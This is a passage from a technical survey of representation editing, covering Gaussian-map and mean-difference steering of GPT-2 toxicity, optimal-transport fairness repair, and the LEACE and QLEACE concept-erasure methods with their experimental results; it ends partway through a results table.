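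Local clustering therefore has to be measured separately. For each of 1,000 biographies, Singh and colleagues counted how many of the 128 nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, had the same gender label. After the Gaussian map, the share was about 52%, the level expected by chance in that dataset. The map reduced the clustering more than the mean-difference shift did.

### The GPT-2 toxicity test

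In 2024, Singh and colleagues also compared the two maps on text generation, using GPT-2 large, a 2019 model. They computed the means and covariances from a balanced set of online comments labelled by people as toxic or harmless, taking the last layer's vector at the last token of each comment. At every step of generation, they applied the map being tested to the last layer's vector only if that vector was closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one. This rule worked better than trained classifiers for deciding when to steer.

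The prompts were 10,000 harmless sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether models produce toxic text. For each prompt the model wrote 25 completions of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored them from 0 to 1. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is how often completions score above 0.5. To check fluency, the researchers computed the perplexity of the completions under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable. They also measured the steered model's own perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which steering should ideally leave unchanged.

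| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of completions | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean-difference shift, selected vectors | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Gaussian map, selected vectors | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean-difference shift, all vectors | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Gaussian map, all vectors | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

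On selected vectors, the Gaussian map lowered expected maximum toxicity by about a quarter, and the shift lowered it by about 15%. The Gaussian map also made the text less fluent. Each map ran only at full strength, so it is unclear whether a stronger shift would have removed as much toxicity at the same perplexity. It might have come close, since applying the shift to all vectors gave almost the same toxicity as applying the Gaussian map to selected ones. The shift's completions were somewhat less fluent, but it did slightly less damage on Wikipedia text.

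The Gaussian map did much more harm when the researchers applied it to every vector, more than doubling the perplexity on Wikipedia, probably because its matrix suits only the toxic cloud. A shift moves every vector by the same amount, but the matrix can move a harmless vector a long way. In the two-dimensional example, applying A to the target cloud would raise its variance along the falling diagonal from 1.8 to 16.2. The Gaussian map therefore depends more than the shift on a good rule for choosing which inputs to steer. The rule in this experiment compares distances to the two means, so it could not work for clouds that differ only in their covariances.

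Several methods that use additional training did better. DExperts, which guides the model with separately trained expert and anti-expert models, reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.21 at a perplexity of 27.2, and Goodtriever, which retrieves stored examples during generation, reached 0.22 at 27.1. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text gave a toxicity of 0.27 at a perplexity of 30.3, about the same as the Gaussian map. Singh and colleagues note that their maps require neither fine-tuning nor gradients during generation.

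They suggest that a mismatch between how the map was fitted and how it was used may explain part of the gap. Its means and covariances came from the last tokens of complete comments, but it was applied at every step, mostly in the middle of unfinished sentences. Vectors at those positions may have a different mean and covariance, and a map that matches the moments of one set of vectors won't necessarily match those of another.

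## Debiasing classifiers by moving groups to a common distribution

A classifier that isn't given a person's gender can still treat men and women differently, because other features, such as working hours or the wording of a biography, correlate with gender. One remedy is to move both groups' features onto a single distribution before the classifier uses them. Statisticians developed this approach, which they call repair, for tables of personal data, years before Singh and colleagues tried the Gaussian map on language model representations.

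### Demographic parity

Let S be a person's group, X the person's features and g(X) a classifier's decision, where 1 is the favourable outcome. The classifier satisfies demographic parity, also called statistical parity, if

$$P\big(g(X)=1\mid S=0\big)=P\big(g(X)=1\mid S=1\big).$$

When there are more than two possible outputs, parity requires each one to occur at the same rate in every group. If X has the same distribution in every group, then so does g(X) for any function g. Repairing the features therefore guarantees parity for every classifier that uses only those features, including classifiers trained later.

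*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) relates parity to how well one can guess the group S from X. Let d be the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of X, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the groups are equally common, the best possible guess of S is wrong with probability (1 − d)/2. The groups' rates of favourable decisions can differ by at most d.

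Lawyers and auditors often instead divide the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions by the other group's rate. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a common rule of thumb is to accept 0.8 or more.

### The cheapest meeting point

Many common distributions would give parity, but some would destroy most of the information in the features. The usual choice is the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution ν that minimises

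$$\sum_s w_s\,W_2(\mu_s,\nu)^2,$$

where μ_s is the distribution of features in group s and w_s is the group's share of the population. Each term is the least average squared movement that takes group s to ν. No other way of bringing the groups together moves people less on average, an argument that *Matching Code and Law* (2017) used to justify the choice.

With two groups, the barycentre lies on the straight-line path between their distributions. If T is the optimal map from group 0 to group 1, a member of group 0 at x moves to w₀x + w₁T(x), and a member of group 1 at T(x) moves to the same point, so the larger group moves less. The average squared movement is w₀w₁W₂(μ₀, μ₁)². For groups of equal size, this is half the average when one group moves all the way onto the other and the other stays put, as it was for shifts. In one dimension, each quantile of the barycentre is the weighted average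 of the groups' corresponding quantiles.

Theorem 4.3 of del Barrio and colleagues connects movement to accuracy. Let η_s(x) be the probability that a member of group s with features x has the favourable outcome, and suppose that η_s changes by at most K per unit of distance. According to the theorem, repair raises the lowest achievable error rate by at most

$$2\sqrt2\,K\Big(\sum_s w_s\,W_2(\mu_s,\nu)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

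compared with a classifier that has the original features and the group label. The barycentre makes this bound as small as possible.

However, the theorem needs a further assumption, because its proof applies the original best classifier to the repaired features, and that classifier still uses the group label. Suppose the features are unrelated to the group, but everyone in group 1 has the favourable outcome and nobody in group 0 does. The features need no repair, so the bound is zero. Yet without the label, a classifier can do no better than guess the more common outcome. The proof works if the outcome depends on the group only through the features, so that η₀ = η₁.

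### Full and partial repair

Groups in real data rarely have equal sizes, so the optimal plan splits some points between several destinations. Moving each point to the average of its destinations leaves the two groups' distributions slightly different. Del Barrio and colleagues instead place a weighted copy of the point at every destination, which makes the distributions identical.

They tested this on the Adult dataset, where the task is to use age, education, working hours, capital gains and capital losses to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained the classifiers on unrepaired data and then repaired 2,500 test cases. Before repair, logistic regression predicted a high income for women about half as often as for men (a ratio of 0.50), with an error rate of 20.6%. Repair raised the ratio to 1 and the error rate only to 20.8%. A random forest, which is a more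 flexible classifier, lost more accuracy. Its ratio rose from 0.48 to 1, but its error rate rose from 16.8% to 20.5%, removing most of its advantage over logistic regression. Repairing each feature separately gave ratios of 0.94 and 1.09 for the two classifiers, with higher error rates of 21.3% and 21.5%.

Partial repair is meant to trade some fairness for accuracy. Geometric repair applies the transport map at partial strength, moving every point a fraction λ of the way to its destination. This can leave the groups easy to tell apart. Suppose one group's feature is spread evenly between 2 and 3 and the other's between −3 and −2, so that full repair moves both to the interval between −½ and ½. The two groups' intervals do not overlap until λ passes 0.8, so a classifier can still identify everyone's group below that value.

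Del Barrio and colleagues therefore propose random repair, which moves each point all the way with probability λ and otherwise leaves it alone. The total variation distance is then at most 1 − λ. On the Adult data, the confidence interval for logistic regression's ratio reached 0.8 at λ = 0.3 with random repair (20.7% error) and at λ = 0.55 with geometric repair (21.4% error). For the random forest, both methods needed λ = 0.5, with error rates of 19.3% for random repair and 20.8% for geometric repair. However, random repair may give two identical people different decisions by chance.

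*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) points out that the barycentre is hard to compute when there are many features. Recent work has mostly focused on better solvers. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) also tries aligning the groups' features and outcome labels jointly, on tabular data such as Adult and the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) trains logistic regressions on data repaired by several solvers, most of which improved fairness. Solvers that work directly on the sample points tended to produce fairer but less accurate classifiers, while solvers that use neural networks preserved accuracy but left part of the gap between groups.

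### Moving predictions instead of features

If only one predictor matters, it is easier to move its outputs. For a model that predicts salaries, parity now requires the predictions to have the same distribution in each group. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) and *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) independently found the most accurate predictor that meets this condition.

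Let f*(x, s) be the best prediction without any fairness constraint, and let ν_s be its distribution in group s, which must have a density. Theorem 2.3 of Chzhen and colleagues states that

$$\min_{g\ \text{fair}}\mathbb{E}\big(f^*(X,S)-g(X,S)\big)^2=\min_{\nu}\sum_s w_s\,W_2(\nu_s,\nu)^2 .$$

The left-hand side is the squared error that parity adds, and it equals the transport cost to the barycentre. The best fair prediction for a person is the average of the predictions at their within-group rank in every group, weighted by group size. Suppose that 40% of applicants belong to group 1 and 60% to group 2. At the 70th percentile, f* predicts $40,000 in group 1 and $50,000 in group 2. Applicants at that percentile in either group then get 0.4 × 40,000 + 0.6 × 50,000 = $46,000.

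Le Gouic and colleagues obtain the same predictor in their Theorem 6. Their more general Theorem 3 gives the increase in prediction error from any constraint that depends only on how predictions are distributed within each group, such as a rule that allows the groups' average predictions to differ only slightly.

Because predictions are single numbers, estimating the map takes little more than sorting two lists. Chzhen and colleagues measure unfairness by comparing the share of each group whose predictions fall below a cut-off, and taking the largest difference over all cut-offs. They prove that, whatever model made the predictions, the expected unfairness after mapping is at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the number of unlabelled examples in the smaller group. With 10,000 examples the bound is 0.06. In an experiment predicting grades in a US survey of young people, their method cut unfairness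 from 0.73 to 0.09 but raised squared error by about a third. The most accurate competing fair method hardly raised the error but left unfairness at 0.50.

*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that this two-step approach can achieve the best possible worst-case error rates, so practitioners can focus on improving the ordinary predictor.

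*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) gives an exact trade-off for partial fairness. A predictor that keeps a fraction α of the original unfairness incurs (1 − √α)² of the error that full fairness would add, so keeping a quarter of the unfairness adds a quarter of that error. Geometric repair has the same proportions when unfairness is measured as a squared transport distance, because moving the groups halfway to the common distribution requires a quarter of the full squared movement and leaves a quarter of the original squared distance between them. The benefit of partial repair depends on how unfairness is measured, since the same halfway move may not reduce the total variation distance at all.

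### Choosing among several classes

A classifier has to pick a class, so the groups' common distribution must be a distribution over classes. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) treats this choice as transport too. Suppose a biography has probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) of belonging to three professions. Choosing the first profession moves this vector to (1, 0, 0). The distance moved, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.3, which is also the probability that the choice is wrong. The classifier's error rate is therefore the average distance that the probability vectors move.

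Their Theorem 3.2 states that the lowest error rate under parity is

$$\min_q\sum_s\frac{w_s}{2}\,W_1(r_s,q),$$

where r_s is the distribution of the true probability vectors in group s, q is the share of people assigned to each class, and W₁ is the least average distance, measured by the sum of absolute differences. Theorem 3.3 adds that the optimal transport maps from each r_s to q form the best fair classifier. It may have to randomise, because a map sometimes splits a point. A relaxed version lets the groups' class shares differ by up to a chosen tolerance.

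Parity still holds by construction when the probabilities are estimated, and the extra error is at most the average distance between the estimated and true vectors. Finite samples leave a gap that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples from the smallest group. Xian and colleagues tested the method on BERT representations of biographies, among other data, and got better combinations of accuracy and parity than with FairProjection, an earlier method.

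### The Bios experiment

Singh and colleagues used the same Bios collection of short web biographies to compare the Gaussian map with the mean-difference shift. They computed one vector per biography with BERT-base, GPT-2 or Llama2-7b, and reduced the Llama vectors to 768 dimensions by principal component analysis. They moved the vectors of male biographies onto those of female ones, instead of moving both to a barycentre. Preliminary experiments suggested that the direction of the move made little difference. They then trained a logistic regression on the edited vectors to predict profession.

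Their measure of bias is the gap in true positive rates. For profession y it is

$$\text{Gap}(y)=P(\hat y=y\mid\text{male},\,y)-P(\hat y=y\mid\text{female},\,y),$$

where ŷ is the predicted profession. The table gives the root mean square over the 28 professions, which gives extra weight to large gaps. It includes LEACE, which erases a concept by applying the same affine map to every input, and the method of Xian and colleagues with a tolerance of 0.1, which did not converge for Llama2-7b.

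| Method | BERT gap | BERT accuracy | GPT-2 gap | GPT-2 accuracy | Llama2-7b gap | Llama2-7b accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.155 | 0.799 | 0.168 | 0.676 | 0.143 | 0.786 |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.797 | 0.093 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.795 |
| Xian and colleagues | 0.146 | 0.742 | 0.112 | 0.627 | – | – |
| Mean-difference shift | 0.141 | 0.797 | 0.094 | 0.670 | 0.139 | 0.797 |
| Gaussian map | 0.093 | 0.785 | 0.070 | 0.660 | 0.085 | 0.783 |

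The Gaussian map gave the smallest gap for all three models. It reduced the gap by about 40% for BERT and Llama2-7b, compared with 9% and 3% for the shift. For GPT-2, the Gaussian map reduced the gap by 58% and the shift by 44%. Accuracy fell by between 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points.

Matching the spread may help because a classifier's decisions depend on cut-offs. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a classifier that predicts "surgeon" for values above 5 would select 2.3% of the shifted source and 16% of the target. After the Gaussian map, every linear score has the same mean and variance in both groups, so such large differences are less likely.

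No theorem guarantees that matching the groups narrows the gap in true positive rates, and complete matching can widen it. Suppose 10% of the men and 2% of the women are surgeons. If men's representations have the same distribution as women's, a classifier that labels every woman correctly will label 2% of the men as surgeons, so it finds all the female surgeons but at most a fifth of the male ones. A perfect classifier has no gap in true positive rates but violates parity. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to Xian and colleagues, whose method aims at parity. The Gaussian map matches only means and covariances, and in this experiment it evidently left most of the information about professions intact.

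Singh and colleagues also compared 2,000 male and 2,000 female biographies pair by pair. In the original Llama2-7b vectors, biographies of the same gender were visibly more similar to each other, and this pattern disappeared after either edit. The two methods differed only on the nearest-neighbour test described earlier, where the Gaussian map did better.

### The dialect experiment

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues controlled how biased the data were. They used Llama2-7b representations of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with positive or negative sentiment inferred from emojis. In every subset, half the tweets were positive and half were in each dialect, but they varied p, the share of the African-American English tweets that were positive.

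Without an edit, the gap in true positive rates between the dialects grew as the data became more biased. Moving the Standard American English vectors onto the African-American English ones removed this dependence, and shifting the mean worked about as well as the Gaussian map. Similar covariances in the two dialects would explain this, since the Gaussian map would then be close to a mean shift.

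Accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 75.1% at p = 0.5, but it was down to 63.5% at p = 0.95. At that level, 95% of the tweets in one dialect are positive and 5% in the other, so dialect alone predicts sentiment very well. The difference between the dialects' means then also includes most of the difference between positive and negative tweets. A map fitted to such data moves tweets along the sentiment direction as well as the dialect direction, and adding a covariance matrix does not prevent this.

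### When the group label is missing

All these maps differ by group, so applying them requires each person's group label. An employer may not have the label or may not be allowed to use it. Chzhen and colleagues leave this case to future work.

One solution to a missing group label is to predict it, as Singh and colleagues did for gender. Their Bios results already include the predictor's few errors, so the missing label does little harm for gender. Other attributes are harder to infer. If the features reveal nothing about a person's group, the groups already have the same distribution and need no repair. Prediction is a problem when the features reveal the group only partly. For example, if two equally common groups have feature distributions with a total variation distance of 0.4, even the best predictor mislabels 30% of people, while a classifier's rates of favourable decisions could still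 differ by 40 percentage points between the groups. LEACE avoids this problem because it applies the same map to everyone.

### Transported points as counterfactuals

Optimal transport can pair each person in one group with a similar person in the other, though the two should not be read as the same person. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) uses such pairs to audit classifiers. In its example, a hiring model takes hair length and work experience as inputs. The auditor pairs each woman with a similar man and collects the women whose outcome differs from their counterpart's. If as many women gain as lose, the model satisfies parity, but comparing the women who gain with those who lose may reveal that it favours women with long hair over women with short hair.

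Black and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs do not establish that gender caused the difference. The pairs also depend on the choice of distance, and the paper gives no general rule for choosing one. For instance, measuring height in metres instead of centimetres makes differences in height almost irrelevant to the pairing.

De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues defend the approach in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021). Suppose Bob is a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. Changing only his gender label produces a very unusual woman. Optimal transport between samples of men and women instead maps him to a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg, which is at least typical of tall women. A causal model could properly answer what Bob's height and weight would be if he were a woman, but someone has to specify the model, and different causal models can fit the same data.

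The two approaches sometimes agree. On data about US law students, De Lara and colleagues compared transport with a published linear causal model of entrance-exam scores and earlier grades. In that model, changing a student's race adds a constant vector to the scores, which is a mean-difference shift. The shift gave some students grade averages above the maximum of 4.0. The transport map kept students within the range of the data but paired outliers badly. The results were otherwise similar. They also prove that optimal transport gives the same answer as the causal model for certain models, including linear ones with additive noise.

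Outside such models, the data cannot determine which map is correct. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the Gaussian map and a flip of one coordinate both turn the source distribution into the target, but they send the same point to quite different places. We can choose the map with the least overall movement, but that choice is not evidence about what would have happened to a person.

The pairing does not affect parity, which depends only on each group's final distribution, but it does determine which individuals gain and which lose. In the salary example, optimal transport keeps everyone's rank within their group, whereas another map could produce the same fair distribution of salaries by paying the least qualified applicants the most.

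## Erasing a concept by matching class means and covariances

Unlike the repair maps in the previous section, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) requires labels only for fitting. It applies one affine map to every input, which gives all classes the same mean. Its quadratic extension, QLEACE, also gives all classes the same covariance, but it uses a separate map for each class and so requires the label of every input it edits. In image experiments, this dependence on labels sometimes made the classes easier to learn than before the edit.

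### LEACE step by step

An affine map r(x) = Px + b turns the difference δ between two class means into Pδ. Linear guardedness requires equal class means, so P must send δ to zero for every pair of classes. *LEACE* proves that the class means of the edited representation are equal exactly when each of its coordinates has zero covariance with the label.

Many matrices meet this condition, including the zero matrix. LEACE is the affine map that meets it with the least average squared movement. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of all the representations together, and let W = Σ^(−1/2). The map has three steps:

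1. Whiten: subtract μ and multiply by W. The cloud now has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
2. Project: delete the part of each point that lies along the whitened differences between class means.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by W⁻¹ and add μ back.

For two classes, the steps combine into

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta .$$

Every point moves along δ, as in mean-difference steering, but the distance depends on the point. The fraction is a linear score that separates the classes (Fisher's linear discriminant, up to scale), and the edit sets this score to zero for every input. LEACE therefore removes a single direction for a binary concept, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes. For k classes, it removes at most k − 1 directions.

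Some steering methods erase a concept by deleting each representation's component along a concept vector. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is the same as LEACE when the data are centred and whitened.

Earlier erasure methods used orthogonal projections, which move each point to the nearest point of a subspace. LEACE uses an oblique projection, because guardedness restricts only which directions the map deletes, not where the points land. In an example from *LEACE*, the first coordinate X₁ and the label Z are independent coin flips with values −1 and +1, and the second coordinate is X₂ = X₁ + Z. An orthogonal projection erases the label by setting X₂ to zero, which moves points by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁, the best guess of X₂ that does not use the label, which reduces the average to 1.

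An oblique projection can also make vectors longer. In early experiments on language models, the vectors at some layers grew until the output was no longer a valid number. The researchers fixed this by mixing in enough of an orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising. The mixture still equalises the class means, because both projections send δ to zero.

### Using the true labels

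If the label of every input is known, a smaller edit is possible. Oracle LEACE predicts the representation from the label by linear regression, subtracts the prediction and adds back the overall mean. For class labels, the best prediction is the class mean m_z, so the result is

$$x'=x-m_z+\mu .$$

For two classes, this is the shift of each class along δ to the overall mean, described earlier. Its average squared movement is p(1 − p)‖δ‖², where p is the share of one class. LEACE has to estimate from x what the oracle version takes from the label, so it moves points further. Its average squared movement is

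$$p(1-p)\,\|\delta\|^2+\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma_w^{-1}\delta},$$

where Σ_w is the average covariance within the classes. The extra term is small when the classes are far apart compared with their spread along the discriminant direction.

On a line, LEACE has only one direction to delete, so it sends every point to the overall mean. Suppose the earlier bell curves, with means 0 and 3 and standard deviations 1 and 2, are equally common. LEACE sends every point to 1.5, with an average squared movement of 4.75. The oracle version moves each curve by 1.5, with an average squared movement of 2.25, and preserves the order of the points within each class.

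### LEACE on language models

*LEACE* reports that deleting one direction from BERT representations of the Bios biographies reduced a logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. For profession prediction, the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE was about 100 times faster than RLACE, an earlier method that searches for the projection by gradient descent.

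Most of this improvement disappeared when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations. Accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Singh and colleagues, who also trained their classifier after the edit, found a similarly small effect for BERT. As with the mean-difference shift, making the means equal does not equalise the share of each group that falls above a cut-off.

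Concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer to erase a concept from a whole language model. Editing one layer changes the input of the next, so the researchers fitted the maps in order, each on representations that the earlier maps had already edited. They targeted part of speech, such as noun or verb. In LLaMA-7B, scrubbing with LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. SAL, an orthogonal projection method, raised it to 3.24, and deleting random directions had no effect.

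The researchers conclude that language models rely heavily on part of speech, but their edits probably did other damage too. In Pythia-12B the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 obtained by guessing each token from its overall frequency. Losing part of speech should not make a model worse than one that ignores context entirely. The other damage may have come from giving later layers inputs unlike any in training.

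A fixed LEACE map also protects only the representations it was fitted to. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that further training can move private information into directions the map doesn't delete, so its method refits the map every five epochs (passes through the training data).

### Polynomial classifiers

LEACE leaves differences in covariance, which a quadratic classifier can use. In the earlier example of two clouds with opposite correlations, the means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing.

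Quirke and Belrose extend the theory of guardedness to polynomial predictors. A predictor of degree N computes a weighted sum of products of up to N coordinates, plus a constant. The average of a product of n coordinates is a moment of order n. First-order moments are means, and together with second-order moments they determine the covariance.

By their Theorem 2.2, if all classes have the same moments up to order N, no polynomial predictor of degree N achieves a lower expected convex loss than the best constant. The proof follows the linear case. Such a predictor's average output over a class depends only on that class's moments up to order N, so every class has the same average output. By Jensen's inequality, always predicting this average gives an expected loss at least as low.

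Theorem 2.3 is a partial converse. If a constant is the best polynomial predictor of degree N, then all classes have the same moments up to order N. This requires some conditions on the loss, which cross-entropy satisfies. The proof again sets the gradient to zero, but with products of coordinates instead of single coordinates.

As with linear guardedness, the guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy. In the earlier example, one class is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other has half its points at −1 and half at +1, so their means and variances match. But a classifier that assigns x to the second class when x² is at least 1 correctly labels every point of that class and 68% of the bell curve, for an accuracy of 84% when the classes are equally common.

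### Deriving QLEACE

QLEACE moves every class to a common mean and covariance, chosen to minimise the average squared movement. For any given target, the Gaussian map moves a class there with the least average squared movement, even if the class is not Gaussian. The best target mean is the overall mean μ, because it is the point with the smallest average squared distance to the data.

For the covariance, write Σ_i for the covariance of class i, w_i for its share of the data and C for the common covariance. Measure all points from their own means, and let G_i be the matrix of the Gaussian map from the common cloud to class i. A point y of the common cloud then has one counterpart G_i y in each class. If y is not the weighted average of its counterparts, moving it to that average reduces the total squared distance. At the optimum, therefore,

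$$\sum_i w_i\,G_i=I .$$

Inserting the formula for the Gaussian map and multiplying by C^(1/2) on both sides gives

$$C=\sum_i w_i\,\big(C^{1/2}\,\Sigma_i\,C^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

This is the equation for the covariance of the Wasserstein barycentre of Gaussian distributions. The unknown C appears on both sides, but the derivation suggests how to find it. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2015), in *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space*, start from a guess for C, move every point to the weighted average of its counterparts, and take the covariance of the result as the next guess. They prove that these guesses converge to the solution, and their simulations converged quickly. QLEACE uses this procedure and then moves each class with

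$$T_i(x)=\mu+G_i^{-1}(x-m_i).$$

In one dimension, the equation sets the shared standard deviation to the weighted average of the classes' standard deviations. Two equally frequent classes with standard deviations 1 and 3 both end up with a standard deviation of 2. Their shared variance is therefore 4, whereas the average of their original variances is 5. QLEACE stretches the narrow class by a factor of 2 and shrinks the wide one to two thirds of its width. If the means are equal, the average squared movement is 1, compared with about 1.06 if both classes moved to a variance of 5.

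The two clouds with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 both have the diagonals as their axes, so the same rule applies along each diagonal. Both become a round cloud with variance 0.8 in every direction, whereas averaging their covariance matrices would give a variance of 1.

### Experiments on images

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found that image classifiers learn to use means and covariances early in training and more complex patterns later. They used the Gaussian map to give images of one class the mean and covariance of another, and networks early in training classified the edited images as the second class. Quirke and Belrose later asked how well a network can learn when the classes don't differ in their means or covariances.

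They edited CIFAR-10 and CIFARNet, which contain small pictures of objects and animals, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. On all three datasets, they trained MLPs (simple feedforward networks) and LeNets (small convolutional networks). On CIFAR-10, they also trained two modern architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2. They varied the width and depth of the networks and averaged the results over five random seeds.

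Their main measure was prequential description length. They trained the network on increasing amounts of data, recorded its loss on separate validation images each time, and took the area under the resulting curve. A high value means the network needs many examples to learn the classes.

Besides LEACE and QLEACE, they tested two approximate methods. Gradient-based erasure adjusts the pixels directly to reduce the differences in mean and covariance while staying close to the original images. It doesn't produce a map that would work on new images. ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE) applies the same projection to every image. The table gives the description lengths for CIFAR-10 after rescaling every pixel coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1.

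| Network | No edit | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

For MLPs and LeNets, matching covariances slowed learning much more than matching means alone. QLEACE raised the MLP's description length by 60%, compared with 19% for LEACE. For ConvNeXt, QLEACE instead cut the description length by two thirds.

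On data without this rescaling, LEACE slowed learning and raised the final loss for every architecture and dataset. Making the networks wider than about 500 to 1,000 neurons did not reduce the description length, so a larger network of the same type probably wouldn't overcome the effect. In the table, however, LEACE's effect on ConvNeXt is within the margin of error.

### Backfiring

Quirke and Belrose use the word "backfiring" for cases where a network ends up with a lower loss on the erased data than on the original data. With QLEACE, ConvNeXt and Swin networks at first learned more slowly than with any other method. After about 16 epochs their loss dropped sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images. Swin's description length was still higher than without an edit, because that measure includes the slow start. MLPs with two or three layers also backfired on CIFARNet, so the effect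 doesn't require a modern architecture.

This happens because QLEACE applies a different map to each class. Pixel values have a fixed range, so all images lie inside a high-dimensional box. Each class's map stretches and tilts this box differently, and a sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognise the resulting shapes.

For example, suppose all coordinates in the two clouds with opposite correlations originally lie between −2 and 2. QLEACE multiplies the positively correlated class by 2/3 along the rising diagonal and by 2 along the falling one, and swaps these factors for the other class. The corner (2, −2) of the original square goes to (4, −4) for the first class but to (1.33, −1.33) for the second. An edited point at (3, −3) must therefore belong to the first class, even though the two classes now have equal means and covariances.

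Oracle LEACE can backfire for the same reason, since it shifts each class's box by a different amount. EleutherAI suspects that oracle LEACE is most useful for editing a frozen model's representations, because a frozen model cannot learn to use traces of the edit. The Gaussian map in the Bios experiment also depended on gender, because it moved only the male biographies. The logistic regression trained on the result was too simple to exploit most such traces, but a deep network might recover gender from them.

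### Matching covariances without labels

LEACE applies the same function to every input, so by the data processing inequality its output cannot contain more information about the label than the input does. ALF-QLEACE has the same property. It first applies LEACE, then finds the direction in which some class's covariance differs most from the classes' average covariance, and deletes that direction for every image. It can repeat the last two steps any number of times.

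However, it has to delete directions, because an invertible matrix applied to all classes cannot make different covariances equal. If the transformed covariances were equal, the original ones would have been equal too. In the two-dimensional example, a single map for both clouds can equalise the covariances by setting the second coordinate to zero, which leaves variance 1 in the first coordinate for both. The average squared movement is 1, compared with 0.4 for QLEACE, and all information in the second coordinate is lost. With many classes and dimensions, deleting a few directions usually leaves some differences in covariance. In one example, deleting 15 directions made a picture of a ship noticeably harder to recognise, while LEACE hardly changed it.

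ALF-QLEACE also slowed learning less than LEACE did in most experiments without rescaled pixels, even though LEACE is its first step. Quirke and Belrose suggest that deleting directions with very high variance makes the remaining data easier to learn from. When they tested this by rescaling the pixels first, ALF-QLEACE slowed MLPs and LeNets more than LEACE did, but slowed ConvNeXt and Swin less. The data processing inequality limits how much information the edited images contain, but not how quickly a network can learn to use it.

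Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all the quadratic methods and consider LEACE reliable. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) includes a similar label-free step. It applies LEACE, deletes the two leading directions of the difference between the class covariances, and then uses an iterative nonlinear eraser.

### Why the method stops at covariances

The polynomial theorem holds for every order, so matching third moments would also defeat cubic classifiers. But the number of distinct moments grows quickly with the order n, and is about dⁿ/n! in d dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so there are about 4.7 million second-order moments and 4.8 billion third-order ones to estimate from only 50,000 training images.

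Affine maps also generally cannot match third moments. In one dimension, an affine map has two parameters, a scale and a shift, and matching the mean and standard deviation fixes both except for the sign of the scale. If one class is symmetric and the other has a long tail on one side, no invertible affine map can give them the same shape.

In more dimensions, the remaining freedom is the rotation U from the derivation of the Gaussian map. For d = 1,000, U has 499,500 angles, far too few to match about 167 million distinct third moments. Rotating whitened data also leaves the sum of its squared third moments unchanged, so no choice of angles can match two classes that differ in this sum. Matching third moments therefore generally requires nonlinear maps, which have no comparable general formula.

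## Erasing a concept from nonlinear classifiers

Even when all classes have the same mean and covariance, a nonlinear classifier can use any other difference between their distributions to tell them apart. To prevent this for every classifier, an edit has to give all classes the same distribution, usually without knowing the input's label.

### What moment matching leaves behind

Avitan and colleagues measured the remaining differences in middle-layer representations from 13 language models for three concepts: gender in biographies, whether a response is safe, and sycophancy. After each edit, they trained a new neural network with 128 hidden units to predict the concept. The table gives its average accuracy over the 13 models. The last column shows results for MANCE++, their nonlinear method, which is described below.

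| Concept | Constant guess | LEACE | LEACE and two covariance directions | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
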